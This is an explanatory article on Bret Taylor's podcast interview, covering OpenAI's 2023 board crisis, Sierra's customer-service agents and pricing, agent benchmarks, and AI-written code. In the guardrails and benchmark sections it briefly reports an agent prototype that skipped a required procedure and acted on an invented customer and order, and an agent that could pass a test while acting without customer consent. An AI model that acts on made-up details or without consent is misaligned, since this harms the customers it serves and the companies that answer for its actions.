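# Bret Taylor on The Knowledge Project: AI agents, the future of software work, and OpenAI

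## Who is Bret Taylor, and how did he come to chair OpenAI's board?

Bret Taylor is an American software engineer and executive. He runs Sierra, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and chairs the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 15 April 2025, Shane Parrish released an interview with him on The Knowledge Project, the interview podcast of Parrish's website Farnam Street. The interview is episode 224, "Bret Taylor: A Vision for AI's Next Frontier", and lasts two hours and eight minutes. Parrish makes the podcast for general listeners interested in business and decision-making. He and Taylor discussed acquisitions, bureaucracy, education, family life, the future of software, AI safety and regulation.

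Much of the talk concerns large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which produce text, code or decisions in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is software that uses such a model to carry out a task, taking actions as well as answering questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at all intellectual work, but in the episode Taylor limits it to what a person can do at a computer.

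Anyone can hear the audio on YouTube, Apple Podcasts or Spotify. The show notes, Parrish's *Bret Taylor*, divide it into 34 timed chapters. The episode page, Farnam Street's *Bret Taylor*, adds a long summary, a dozen takeaways and a few short quotations. The transcript is on a separate Farnam Street page, also titled *Bret Taylor* but numbered 223 instead of 224, and only members can read past Taylor's first answer. Most of what the public can read of the episode is therefore Farnam Street's paraphrase. Some of its boldest sentences, such as the forecast that software engineering will be unrecognisable within two years, appear without quotation marks.

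Taylor discusses safety and regulation for about eight minutes and the role of a board for just under three. No chapter covers Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, which brought Taylor to the company. Taylor has described those events on two other podcasts, Latent Space and Masters of Scale.

### Taylor's career

Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and joined Google after the dot-com crash. He helped create Google Maps there. In Latent Space's *The AI Architect*, an interview for AI engineers, he confirmed the story that he rewrote the program's browser code in one weekend and cut it to about a tenth of its size. He said he could do this because he had written much of the original code and had since learned what he wished he had known at the start. He still describes himself as an engineer first.

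He went on to start FriendFeed, a social network, and sold it to Facebook, where he became chief technology officer. He also started Quip, which made software for shared documents, and sold it to Salesforce, a large supplier of business software. He rose to be Salesforce's co-chief executive and, according to Masters of Scale, led its $28 billion purchase of Slack. When he joined OpenAI's board, Fortune (2023) noted that he had chaired Twitter's.

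After Salesforce, Taylor founded Sierra with Clay Bavor. Sierra builds agents that deal with a company's customers in the company's name, so Taylor has a commercial stake in much of what he told Parrish. Sierra benefits if language models keep improving and if consumer brands buy their agents from a specialist. When he spoke to Latent Space, Taylor said he owned no equity in OpenAI.

By his own account, Taylor came late to modern AI. When Parrish opened by asking about his first "aha moment", Taylor named two. One was seeing a picture of an avocado chair from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, in the summer of 2022, though he said he might be off by a year. He had not followed the field since the "Transformers paper", which introduced the network design behind today's language models, and his reaction was "I had no idea computers could do that." He said he didn't foresee what would follow,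 but realised he should be watching OpenAI. The other was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time he left Salesforce. On Latent Space, he doubted whether he would have started another company without ChatGPT.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that had developed under it. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

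On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman. In its statement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors' work, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. Three more people then left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

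Taylor told Latent Space that he saw the news on social media like everyone else. On Saturday he spoke to both D'Angelo and Altman, and because each side had some trust in him, he became "the mediator for lack of a better word". That morning, a backup company called Phoenix was already taking shape at Altman's house. Brockman covers this in his own Knowledge Project interview, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*.

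On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Monday the staff were in revolt. Hundreds of them signed a letter asking the board to bring back Altman and Brockman, Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported, and they threatened to leave en masse. They could have gone to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had hired Altman and Brockman, though it lost the pair a couple of days later, according to WRAL TechWire. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter for Altman's reinstatement. He testified at a trial in 2026 that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Associated Press'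 *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

Under a settlement reached late on Tuesday 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. The new board initially had three members: Taylor as chair, former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member to stay from the old board. OpenAI formalized the arrangement on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

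### The WilmerHale review

On Latent Space, Taylor described the other half of the bargain as a review that would properly adjudicate the old board's concerns. He and Summers formed the committee to oversee it. On 8 December they announced, in an update to Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

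WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. It concluded that the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and reasons, which did not include product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The firm found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also found that the directors had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

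The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat. Three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Taylor told reporters that the previous directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

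These findings are more favorable to the old board than the outcome might suggest. They establish that the directors had stopped trusting Altman but leave open the central question of whether he had given them cause. OpenAI released no fuller account, and in April 2026 Tech Brew, drawing on a New Yorker investigation, reported that the inquiry had produced no written report. The timing was also awkward, because Altman had been back for more than two weeks when Taylor's committee announced its choice of lawyers, and a finding against him would have undone the settlement Taylor had just mediated.

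### Toner's account and Taylor's reply

When she left, Toner wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company", not about slowing OpenAI's work, as Fortune (2023) reported. She gave more detail in May 2024 on The TED AI Show, in an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases resorted to "outright lying to the board". According to Toner, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman lied to other directors to try to push her out after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that portrayed the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival developer, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said he had an innocuous explanation for each incident, and that only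 after years of such incidents did the four directors conclude that they could not believe what he told them. She and McCauley also argued in The Economist that self-governance by AI companies "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May that they did not accept the claims. They wrote that WilmerHale had examined the matter with ample input from both women and had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They themselves had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. They added that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They regretted that Toner kept returning to the subject.

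The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Toner had said that Altman deceived the board, not that he deceived investors or customers or that the board dismissed him over an unsafe product. WilmerHale's published findings don't address whether he deceived the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* (2024) and judged the reply close to a corroboration. One commenter there added that Altman would naturally be open with a new board at first, so its good impression of him is little evidence of how he had treated the old one. Another disagreed, arguing that lies to a board would presumably mandate removal, so WilmerHale probably found no evidence of any, and that neither Toner nor McCauley has published proof of one. That inference is fair, though it rests on a summary that Taylor's own committee released.

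More evidence emerged in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified again that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Even Murati, who had worked for Altman's return, said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Taylor testified for OpenAI and called Altman "forthright with me and the other board members".

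The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, not whether Altman was honest with his directors in 2023. Four people who worked with Altman at the time have given similar testimony about his honesty with the directors, while Taylor can vouch only for the period after he arrived.

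### Why Taylor took the post

Taylor explained why he agreed to chair OpenAI's board in a Masters of Scale interview with Reid Hoffman, a friend of his, an investor in Sierra and a former OpenAI director. He said OpenAI had inspired him, first with DALL-E and then with ChatGPT, and he thought it important that the organisation exist. For a time he had been "pretty concerned it might all fall apart". He also had a practical reason: Altman and the outgoing board had both phoned him, and there were few people they both trusted.

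He told Latent Space much the same. He called himself a "meaningful bystander" with no particular stake in the outcome, and said it bothered him that OpenAI might dissolve in a weekend. He said anyone hoping to put the company back together could not be "a single issue voter", so he tried to stay dispassionate and understand why the board had acted. In both interviews he was more concerned with keeping OpenAI together than with establishing which side had been right, which is consistent with his later impatience with Toner.

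Taylor told Hoffman that while he was considering the offer, he asked his lawyer, half in jest, whether he would be "a fiduciary to humanity". The lawyer laughed and said that he more or less would. Taylor compared OpenAI's mission to an inkblot test, since some people see a need to bring AI to someone with a cheap phone and a poor connection, while others see a need to prevent the machine takeover of the *Terminator* films.

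Taylor said on joining the board that his role would be temporary, and about a year later he told Latent Space that he would not be on the board forever and wanted to concentrate on Sierra. In July 2026, when two bank chief executives became directors, he was still chairing the boards of both the nonprofit foundation and the company, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

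## What does Taylor mean by an AI agent, and how does Sierra make money from one?

In the episode, Taylor compared Sierra's agents, which talk to customers by chat or phone, to a website. A website offers a fixed list of functions chosen by the company, in Farnam Street's paraphrase. Someone whose problem is not on the list, or who has two problems at once, must guess which page comes closest. With a conversational agent, "the agency goes to the customer," as Taylor put it. Customers describe the problem in their own words, and the software works out what to do.

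Sierra's other founder, Clay Bavor, gave a more everyday example in 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. Few people know where in an insurer's app to add someone to their policy, but anyone can ask for it in a sentence. He compared the change to the move from Yahoo's old directory, where users clicked through categories, to Google, where they typed what they wanted.

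Taylor then argues that if customers would rather explain what they want than navigate a website or app, they will go to the agent first, and each company will want a single branded agent that can handle everything. He told an audience of founders that within five years the vast majority of digital interactions would happen through an agent, according to Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra*. He expected agents to displace websites and apps without fully replacing them.

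The comparison with a website is persuasive, but it overstates how much control passes to the customer. An agent can return an order or change a flight only if the company has connected it to the software that does so, and only under the company's rules. The company still decides what customers can get, even if they are freer in how they ask for it. Sierra's agents also may not mainly replace websites. By October 2025 they were handling more conversations by voice than by text, according to the research firm Sacra, and this suggests that many of them replace call centres.

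### Guardrails and the model underneath

A language model on its own makes a poor customer-service agent. It has no record of anyone's order, and it can make up the missing details. Bavor said Sierra gave an early prototype a five-step procedure for returns. The prototype skipped to the last step and tried to return shoes for a customer and order number it had made up.

Guardrails are limits on what an agent may say or do. Some are ordinary code, and others are written rules that the model has to follow. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated airline, built by Sierra's researchers, that has both kinds. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the booking software returns an error. But no code stops the agent from charging for the wrong number of bags, so it must read the baggage policy and apply it correctly. Code is safer,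 but a company can't turn every rule and exception into code.

Sierra also has "supervisor" agents, other models that review the first one's work. Bavor explained that language models are better at spotting errors in their output than at avoiding them, but he said "we can't yet declare victory" over invented answers.

Taylor also wants companies to keep the design of the customer's experience separate from the model. The design covers what the agent is for, how it talks, which rules it follows and when it brings in a person. Developers replace their models every few months, and a company that tunes this design to one model may have to redo the work for the next. Sierra therefore has its clients set goals and guardrails in Sierra's software and chooses the models itself, which makes clients dependent on Sierra instead of a model developer. In Farnam Street's paraphrase, Taylor also said that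 no consumer brand could reasonably maintain its own AI infrastructure at the present pace of change.

A client's rules can't be completely separated from the model either, because two models may behave differently under the same instructions. Sierra reported in a post on its banking test that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was better calibrated on one measure than the "more eager" 4.6. A client may not need to rewrite its rules when the model changes, but someone has to retest the agent.

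### The Air Canada chatbot

Taylor uses Air Canada as an example of what can go wrong. According to Farnam Street's summary, an AI "hallucinated" (made up) a bereavement policy that the airline then legally had to honor. Bavor told a similar story in 2024, recalling a court case over about 500 Canadian dollars. He thought the chatbot ran on a language model but wasn't sure.

The case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. But it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price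 tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot's answer because the chatbot was part of its website, and Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees.

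Taylor's example is therefore right on its main point, that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. The tribunal awarded compensation for the misleading answer, which came to about the same amount as honoring the invented policy. But the ruling does not show that a language model hallucinated. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it is unlikely to have been a language model, because Moffatt used it in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bavor himself described the customer-service chatbots of about that time as piles of hard-coded rules. An employee may have written the wrong answer into a script.

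Air Canada would have been liable whether a script or a language model gave the wrong answer, but the remedy differs. A company can correct a faulty script once, while a language model can later produce new wrong answers and so needs the continuing checks Taylor recommends. The Air Canada case is weak evidence for those checks.

### Paying by outcome

Most business software is sold by subscription, with a yearly fee for each employee who uses it. Sierra mainly charges by outcome. Taylor said that, for a typical client, Sierra charges a pre-agreed rate each time the agent resolves an issue by itself, and nothing if the agent has to pass the customer to a person. He compared this to a salesperson's commission.

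Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a retailer's customers start 10,000 conversations in a month and Sierra charges $1.50 for each one its agent resolves. If the agent resolves 60% of them, the retailer pays $9,000. If Sierra improves the agent until it resolves 80%, the retailer pays $12,000, and its staff have 2,000 fewer conversations to handle.

A supplier that charges per employee has the opposite incentive, according to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. As its AI improves, its client needs fewer call-centre employees and so buys fewer licences. Taylor thinks this gives start-ups an opportunity, because established companies find it harder to change how they charge than to catch up on technology. Zendesk, a large supplier of customer-service software, is nevertheless moving towards outcome pricing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation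 for AI customer service agents*.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as resolved. If 1,000 of the retailer's 8,000 "resolved" customers had given up and closed the window, the retailer would have paid $1,500 for failures recorded as successes. Siena, a rival vendor, complains that the industry has no standard definition. It says that Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has an AI model judge whether the issue was probably solved, and that vendors often treat silence as satisfaction. It also claims that some vendors have counted one conversation as two resolutions, or counted customers as resolved when they asked for a person and never reached one. Siena has an interest in discrediting its competitors' figures, but vendors can indeed be paid for customers who gave up.

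Sierra agrees the criteria for each outcome with the client beforehand. It says that "in most cases" it charges nothing for an unresolved or escalated conversation, a slightly weaker claim than Taylor's. It may charge per conversation where outcome pricing doesn't suit the work, as when an agent only greets callers and directs them elsewhere. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), published eighteen months after the company first set out the model, is more open about its limits. It says that outcome pricing is harder to run than subscriptions, and that it works only where the software acts largely on its own and clearly produces the result. Otherwise, it says, the two sides end up in "an endless debate".

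A contract can settle that debate between Sierra and its client, but the customer has no say. For many outcomes this does no harm, since someone who wants an insurance claim paid is as pleased as the insurer's management when the agent gets it done. But Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) also lists "a subscriber saved" among the outcomes Sierra charges for. When a subscriber contacts a company to cancel, Sierra earns its fee if the agent persuades them to stay. A better offer may satisfy everyone, but the agent is still working towards the company's goal, which is in some tension with Taylor's remark about agency going to the customer.

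### How reliable are the agents?

Sierra's researchers published τ-bench (tau-bench) in June 2024 to measure whether an agent can do this kind of work. In each test, a language model plays a customer with hidden instructions. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written company policy, and uses software tools to look up and change records.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its messages include both amounts and the only change to the shop's database is the return of the bottle. The test is quick and objective, but it can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it made the return without the customer's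 explicit consent.

They also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it for one task, they run the task n times, count the c successes, and calculate C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. That suits someone who can test several pieces of code and keep the one that works, but an agent usually gets only one attempt to help a customer with a cancelled flight.

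Small failure rates compound quickly under pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. Real agents do better than this calculation implies, because some tasks are easy for them and they fail others almost every time. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. If every retail task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. A company could use this pattern by giving the agent only the kinds of request it handles consistently.

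Those scores are now out of date, and the original test had faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, though *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, reports that some are still unsolvable and that the scoring overstates some models' performance. In June 2025 Sierra added a telecoms test, in which the customer also has to carry out steps on a phone. Claude Opus 4.6 has scored 99.3% on it, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which leaves little room for improvement.

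In March 2026, Sierra responded with harder tests, which it described in *𝜏³-Bench*. One simulates a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. It completed only 40% when given exactly the right documents, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Sierra later reported a best score of about 37%.

Another test covers phone calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks, against about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. A common failure was mishearing a name or email address, which left the agent unable to verify the caller. This result matters more to Sierra than the telecoms score because so much of its work is now by voice. Voice agents have improved quickly, though, and in May 2026 Sierra's researcher Victor Barres wrote that they had closed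 most of the gap with text agents that don't reason.

The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AI can build a customer-service agent. It gave coding agents the records a business might keep, a simulated client to question and a limit on running costs. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents designed by experts. The coding agents searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, asked the client almost nothing and kept the first design that ran. The wide gap supports Taylor's case for buying from a specialist, but Sierra is such a specialist and its researchers designed the test, so outside confirmation would be useful.

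A competitor's test of finished agents gave similar results. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), whose code Salesforce hosts, tested sixteen agent systems on 555 simulated customer-relations tasks. The systems passed between 64% and 84% of the tasks, and those near the top differed sharply in cost and in how reliable they were across different kinds of business.

All these customers are simulated, and real people may be vaguer, angrier or more easily confused. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how differently people behave from simulated customers when they play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. But these people were still following a script, with no money or journey of their own at stake.

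Bavor reported in 2024 that one client's agent resolved more than 70% of real customers' inquiries, and that customers rated Sierra's agents about 4.5 out of 5, sometimes higher than human staff. He pointed out that the staff often get the hardest cases, including customers who are already angry. A company would learn more by randomly assigning similar inquiries to agents and staff, then asking customers a week later whether their problem was solved.

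### Sierra since the episode

On 23 November 2026, Taylor and Bavor announced that Sierra was raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation, with the investment firms Greenoaks and Lightspeed leading the round. They did not say that the deal had closed. Stanciuc reported that Sierra raised $950 million in May at a $15.8 billion valuation, and the jobs site Built In mentions an earlier round at about $4.5 billion.

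Sierra puts its annual recurring revenue at over $400 million. Sacra estimates that it rose from $26 million at the end of 2024 to $100 million in November 2025, $200 million in May 2026 and $400 million in October. The measure comes from subscription software, where a company can add up its contracts. Sierra charges by outcome, so its figure presumably depends in part on how many outcomes clients will keep buying. Investors are paying about 75 times that revenue, a price that makes sense only if they expect growth to continue for years.

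Sierra has hundreds of clients, and says they include almost half of the Fortune 50, the 50 largest American companies by revenue. Half of its clients have annual revenue above $1 billion and a quarter above $10 billion, according to Sierra's *Year two in review*. Many are banks and insurers, including JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC and Prudential Financial. Stanciuc reported that the insurer Guardian recently handed Sierra a million dental calls a year. Sierra's agents can now also take card payments.

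This growth is good evidence that big companies will pay for agents, including companies with strict regulators and much to lose from a wrong answer. It also supports part of what Taylor told Parrish, since some of the work now goes beyond answering complaints. Rocket Mortgage uses Sierra to originate home loans, and Redfin uses it for property search. Salesforce, Taylor's former employer, has drawn a similar conclusion about the market and agreed in June 2026 to pay $3.6 billion for Fin, one of Sierra's competitors.

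## How fast did he expect AI to change software and work, and was he right?

Taylor expects AI to change software first and fastest, and much of the rest of the economy slowly. Both expectations follow from his definition of AGI, which covers only what a person can do "at a computer". In Farnam Street's summary, the system must do those tasks at least as well as a person and generalise to fields it wasn't specifically trained in. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it can't do anything else.

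The words "at a computer" exclude physical work. Taylor also accepts that many fields are limited by something other than intelligence. His main example is medicine, where an AI might find a promising drug quickly, but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait to see what happens. He made the same point about removing carbon from the air on Latent Space in February 2025, since someone has to build the equipment however good the idea is. In early 2026, he told Cheeky Pint, Stripe co-founder John Collison's interview podcast, that superintelligence might help a flower shop a little, but someone would still be trimming the stems.

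He credits the economist Tyler Cowen with the question of which parts of the economy are limited by a lack of intelligence. In the Latent Space transcript, Taylor adds that prices will rise in the fields that absorb AI quickly. Economists usually expect the reverse. In what they call Baumol's cost disease, prices rise in fields where productivity stands still, because employers there must compete for workers with fields where it is growing. Flowers would become more expensive relative to software. This effect supports Taylor's argument better than his own version does, since the slow fields would take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

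### Data, computing power and algorithms

Developers can improve a model with more data, more computing power or better algorithms. Any of the three can run short, because the supply of good text is finite, data centres are expensive, and new ideas are unpredictable. But Taylor argued that an advance in one often relieves a shortage in another. With many capable people working on all three, he thought no single shortage would stop progress permanently.

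His example was the better algorithm behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers can give such a model problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and reinforce the steps that led to correct answers. The model's own attempts become training material, which eases the shortage of text. Developers can also use computing power to answer users' hard questions, instead of using nearly all of it for training.

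This explains how progress can get past an obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that it will always do so in time. The method also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. All three inputs depend on money, so they could all slow at once if investors lost confidence.

So far, events have favored Taylor. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, came out in November 2026. That proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research alarmed many in the industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). But progress has been uneven. The best models Sierra tested still failed most of the tasks at its simulated bank, even though all of that work is done at a computer.

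Taylor thought only a few companies could afford to build foundation models, the large general models that others rent or adapt. In Farnam Street's paraphrase, the world's fourth-best language model would need enormous capital and might earn little. He expected the market to consolidate as cloud computing had. A company pursuing AGI can justify the expense because the reward might be unlimited, while everyone else should rent. Even models that anyone can download, such as Meta's, run on computers that someone has to pay for. Meta can afford to give models away because this wins over developers and may weaken its competitors' products.

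On Cheeky Pint, Taylor said a new frontier model appeared every month, and Collison said the leader was only months ahead. Such a short lead gives a developer little time to earn back the cost of a model, which should discourage newcomers. But it also lets latecomers catch up, which limits what the leaders can charge. Taylor has interests on both sides, since he chairs a company that sells access to models and runs another that buys it.

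### Why he wants new programming languages

Taylor bases his argument about programming on the fact that people designed today's languages for people. He said in the episode that their designers made it "easy for the author of code to type it quickly". Python is his main example. Anderson (2025), in *My Reflections on Bret Taylor’s Podcast Conversation with Shane Parrish*, places this argument about half an hour into the recording and illustrates it with a variable called "name". A Python programmer can store "Dave" in it and later replace that with a list of numbers without getting an error. This makes programs quick to write but harder to check.

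That trade made sense while programmers' time was the main expense. If AI can produce code for almost nothing, the work in short supply is checking that the code is right. Taylor told Latent Space that having people read every line will limit how much the machines can do, but that not doing so is "totally unsafe". He therefore wants languages that make code easier to check, even if they make it more tedious to write.

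Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most code that could misuse memory, a common source of security holes. Many programmers avoid Rust because satisfying the compiler is laborious, but an AI can do that work. The person in charge can then check that a program is memory-safe by compiling it, without reading the code. Taylor called this "a very modest form of formal verification".

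Full formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program does what its specification says. Suppose a function finds the midpoint between two whole numbers, *low* and *high*, by calculating (*low* + *high*) / 2 and rounding down. A programmer tries 2 and 8, then a dozen more pairs, and every answer is correct. But in many programming languages, an ordinary whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If *low* and *high* are both 1,500,000,000, their sum is too big and typically wraps around to a negative number, so the function returns −647,483,648. Tests check only the pairs that someone thought to try, out of more than two quintillion possible pairs.

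A proof covers them all. The specification could be that whenever 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high* ≤ 2,147,483,647, the result lies between *low* and *high*. The obvious formula fails this, and an attempt to prove it would expose the oversized sum. The formula *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2 passes:

- Since *high* is at least *low*, the difference lies between 0 and *high*, so it is never too big.
- Half the difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and the whole difference.
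- Adding that half to *low* gives a number between *low* and *high*.

The example also complicates Taylor's ranking of languages. Rust's compiler would accept the faulty formula because the mistake is arithmetic and doesn't misuse memory, but Python would calculate the right answer because its whole numbers can grow as large as necessary.

A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. A function that always returned *low* would satisfy the specification above but be useless. Taylor recognised this problem on Latent Space, where he said most specifications are incomplete. A product document may describe what a button does but not what happens if someone presses it while the internet is down. An engineer usually chooses a reasonable behaviour, and an AI agent will do the same, perhaps without telling anyone. A document that covered every case would be as detailed as the program itself.

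He still thinks programmers should aim much higher. In *Building in the Era of Autonomous Software Development* (Backchannel, 2024), an essay from four months before the episode, he warned that AI was adding software with the same kinds of flaws as before and less oversight. He asked why every program shouldn't be verifiably correct if AI is doing all the work.

### Checking became the bottleneck

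Taylor was right about where the difficulty would move. In January 2026, Software Engineering Daily (2026), a podcast for programmers, said the bottleneck was shifting from generating code to planning, review, deployment and coordination. In April, the programmer Simon Willison said it had moved to testing (Willison 2026, *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*). The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discussed code review as the next bottleneck in Every's *Transcript*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team, said the obvious limit was "how fast can you verify that things are correct", according to StationLM.

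But the industry has mostly responded by adding tests and AI reviewers, and has turned to proofs much less. OpenAI requires an automated AI security check of every proposed code change and blocks any change it flags, according to 龙's article *Codex主管Tibo* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Sottiaux said in the article that the reviewing models were already better than people at finding errors. Taylor had told Latent Space he would be disappointed if AI reviewing Python was the best anyone could do. An AI reviewer can find many mistakes, but unlike a proof, it can't establish that none remain.

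New languages have made less progress still. Steve Klabnik, co-author of the standard book on Rust, has used Anthropic's Claude extensively to build one, according to Practical AI. That shows AI can help create a language, but getting people to adopt it is harder. Meanwhile, AI still writes Python. Talk Python's *Monty* (2026) presents a program that runs AI-written Python inside a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can do little damage. Its creator, Samuel Colvin, wrote the program in Rust, so AI can keep writing in Python, the more convenient language, while the software that runs its code is written in the safer one.

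One good reason for the delay is that models learn from existing code, and a new language has little of it. Sottiaux's team chose Rust for Codex's command-line program because they wanted it to be robust, secure and efficient, even though models were then much worse at Rust than at Python. Another reason, raised by one of the Latent Space hosts, is that as long as people may have to step in, the code must be in a language they can read.

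In 2025 Taylor called AI-written Python a "local maximum", meaning the best version of an approach that people will eventually have to abandon. A year later he said almost the same about instructing agents through plain text files, but he couldn't yet picture what should come next.

### The forecasts

Farnam Street attributes three forecasts to Taylor, all paraphrased, and none of their deadlines has passed. The first two are that "most current software development practices will be obsolete within two years" and that "the entire craft of software engineering will be unrecognizable" in the same period, which ends in April 2027. The third is that "every line of code written today will be obsolete within five years", or by April 2030.

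The wording deserves some caution because Anderson took his notes from the audio. His account of the programming discussion gives no deadline. Two months earlier, Latent Space pressed Taylor on whether Rust would overtake Python in thirty years. He said he hoped for something new altogether but wasn't sure that counted as a prediction.

Still, the change has been fast. Taylor told Cheeky Pint that coding agents had transformed in four months, which fits Willison's "November inflection point". Taylor was trying to stop writing code and found it emotionally hard, because he had always been proud of how elegant his code was. He predicted that most Silicon Valley companies would stop writing code by hand during 2026, but wasn't sure about companies elsewhere.

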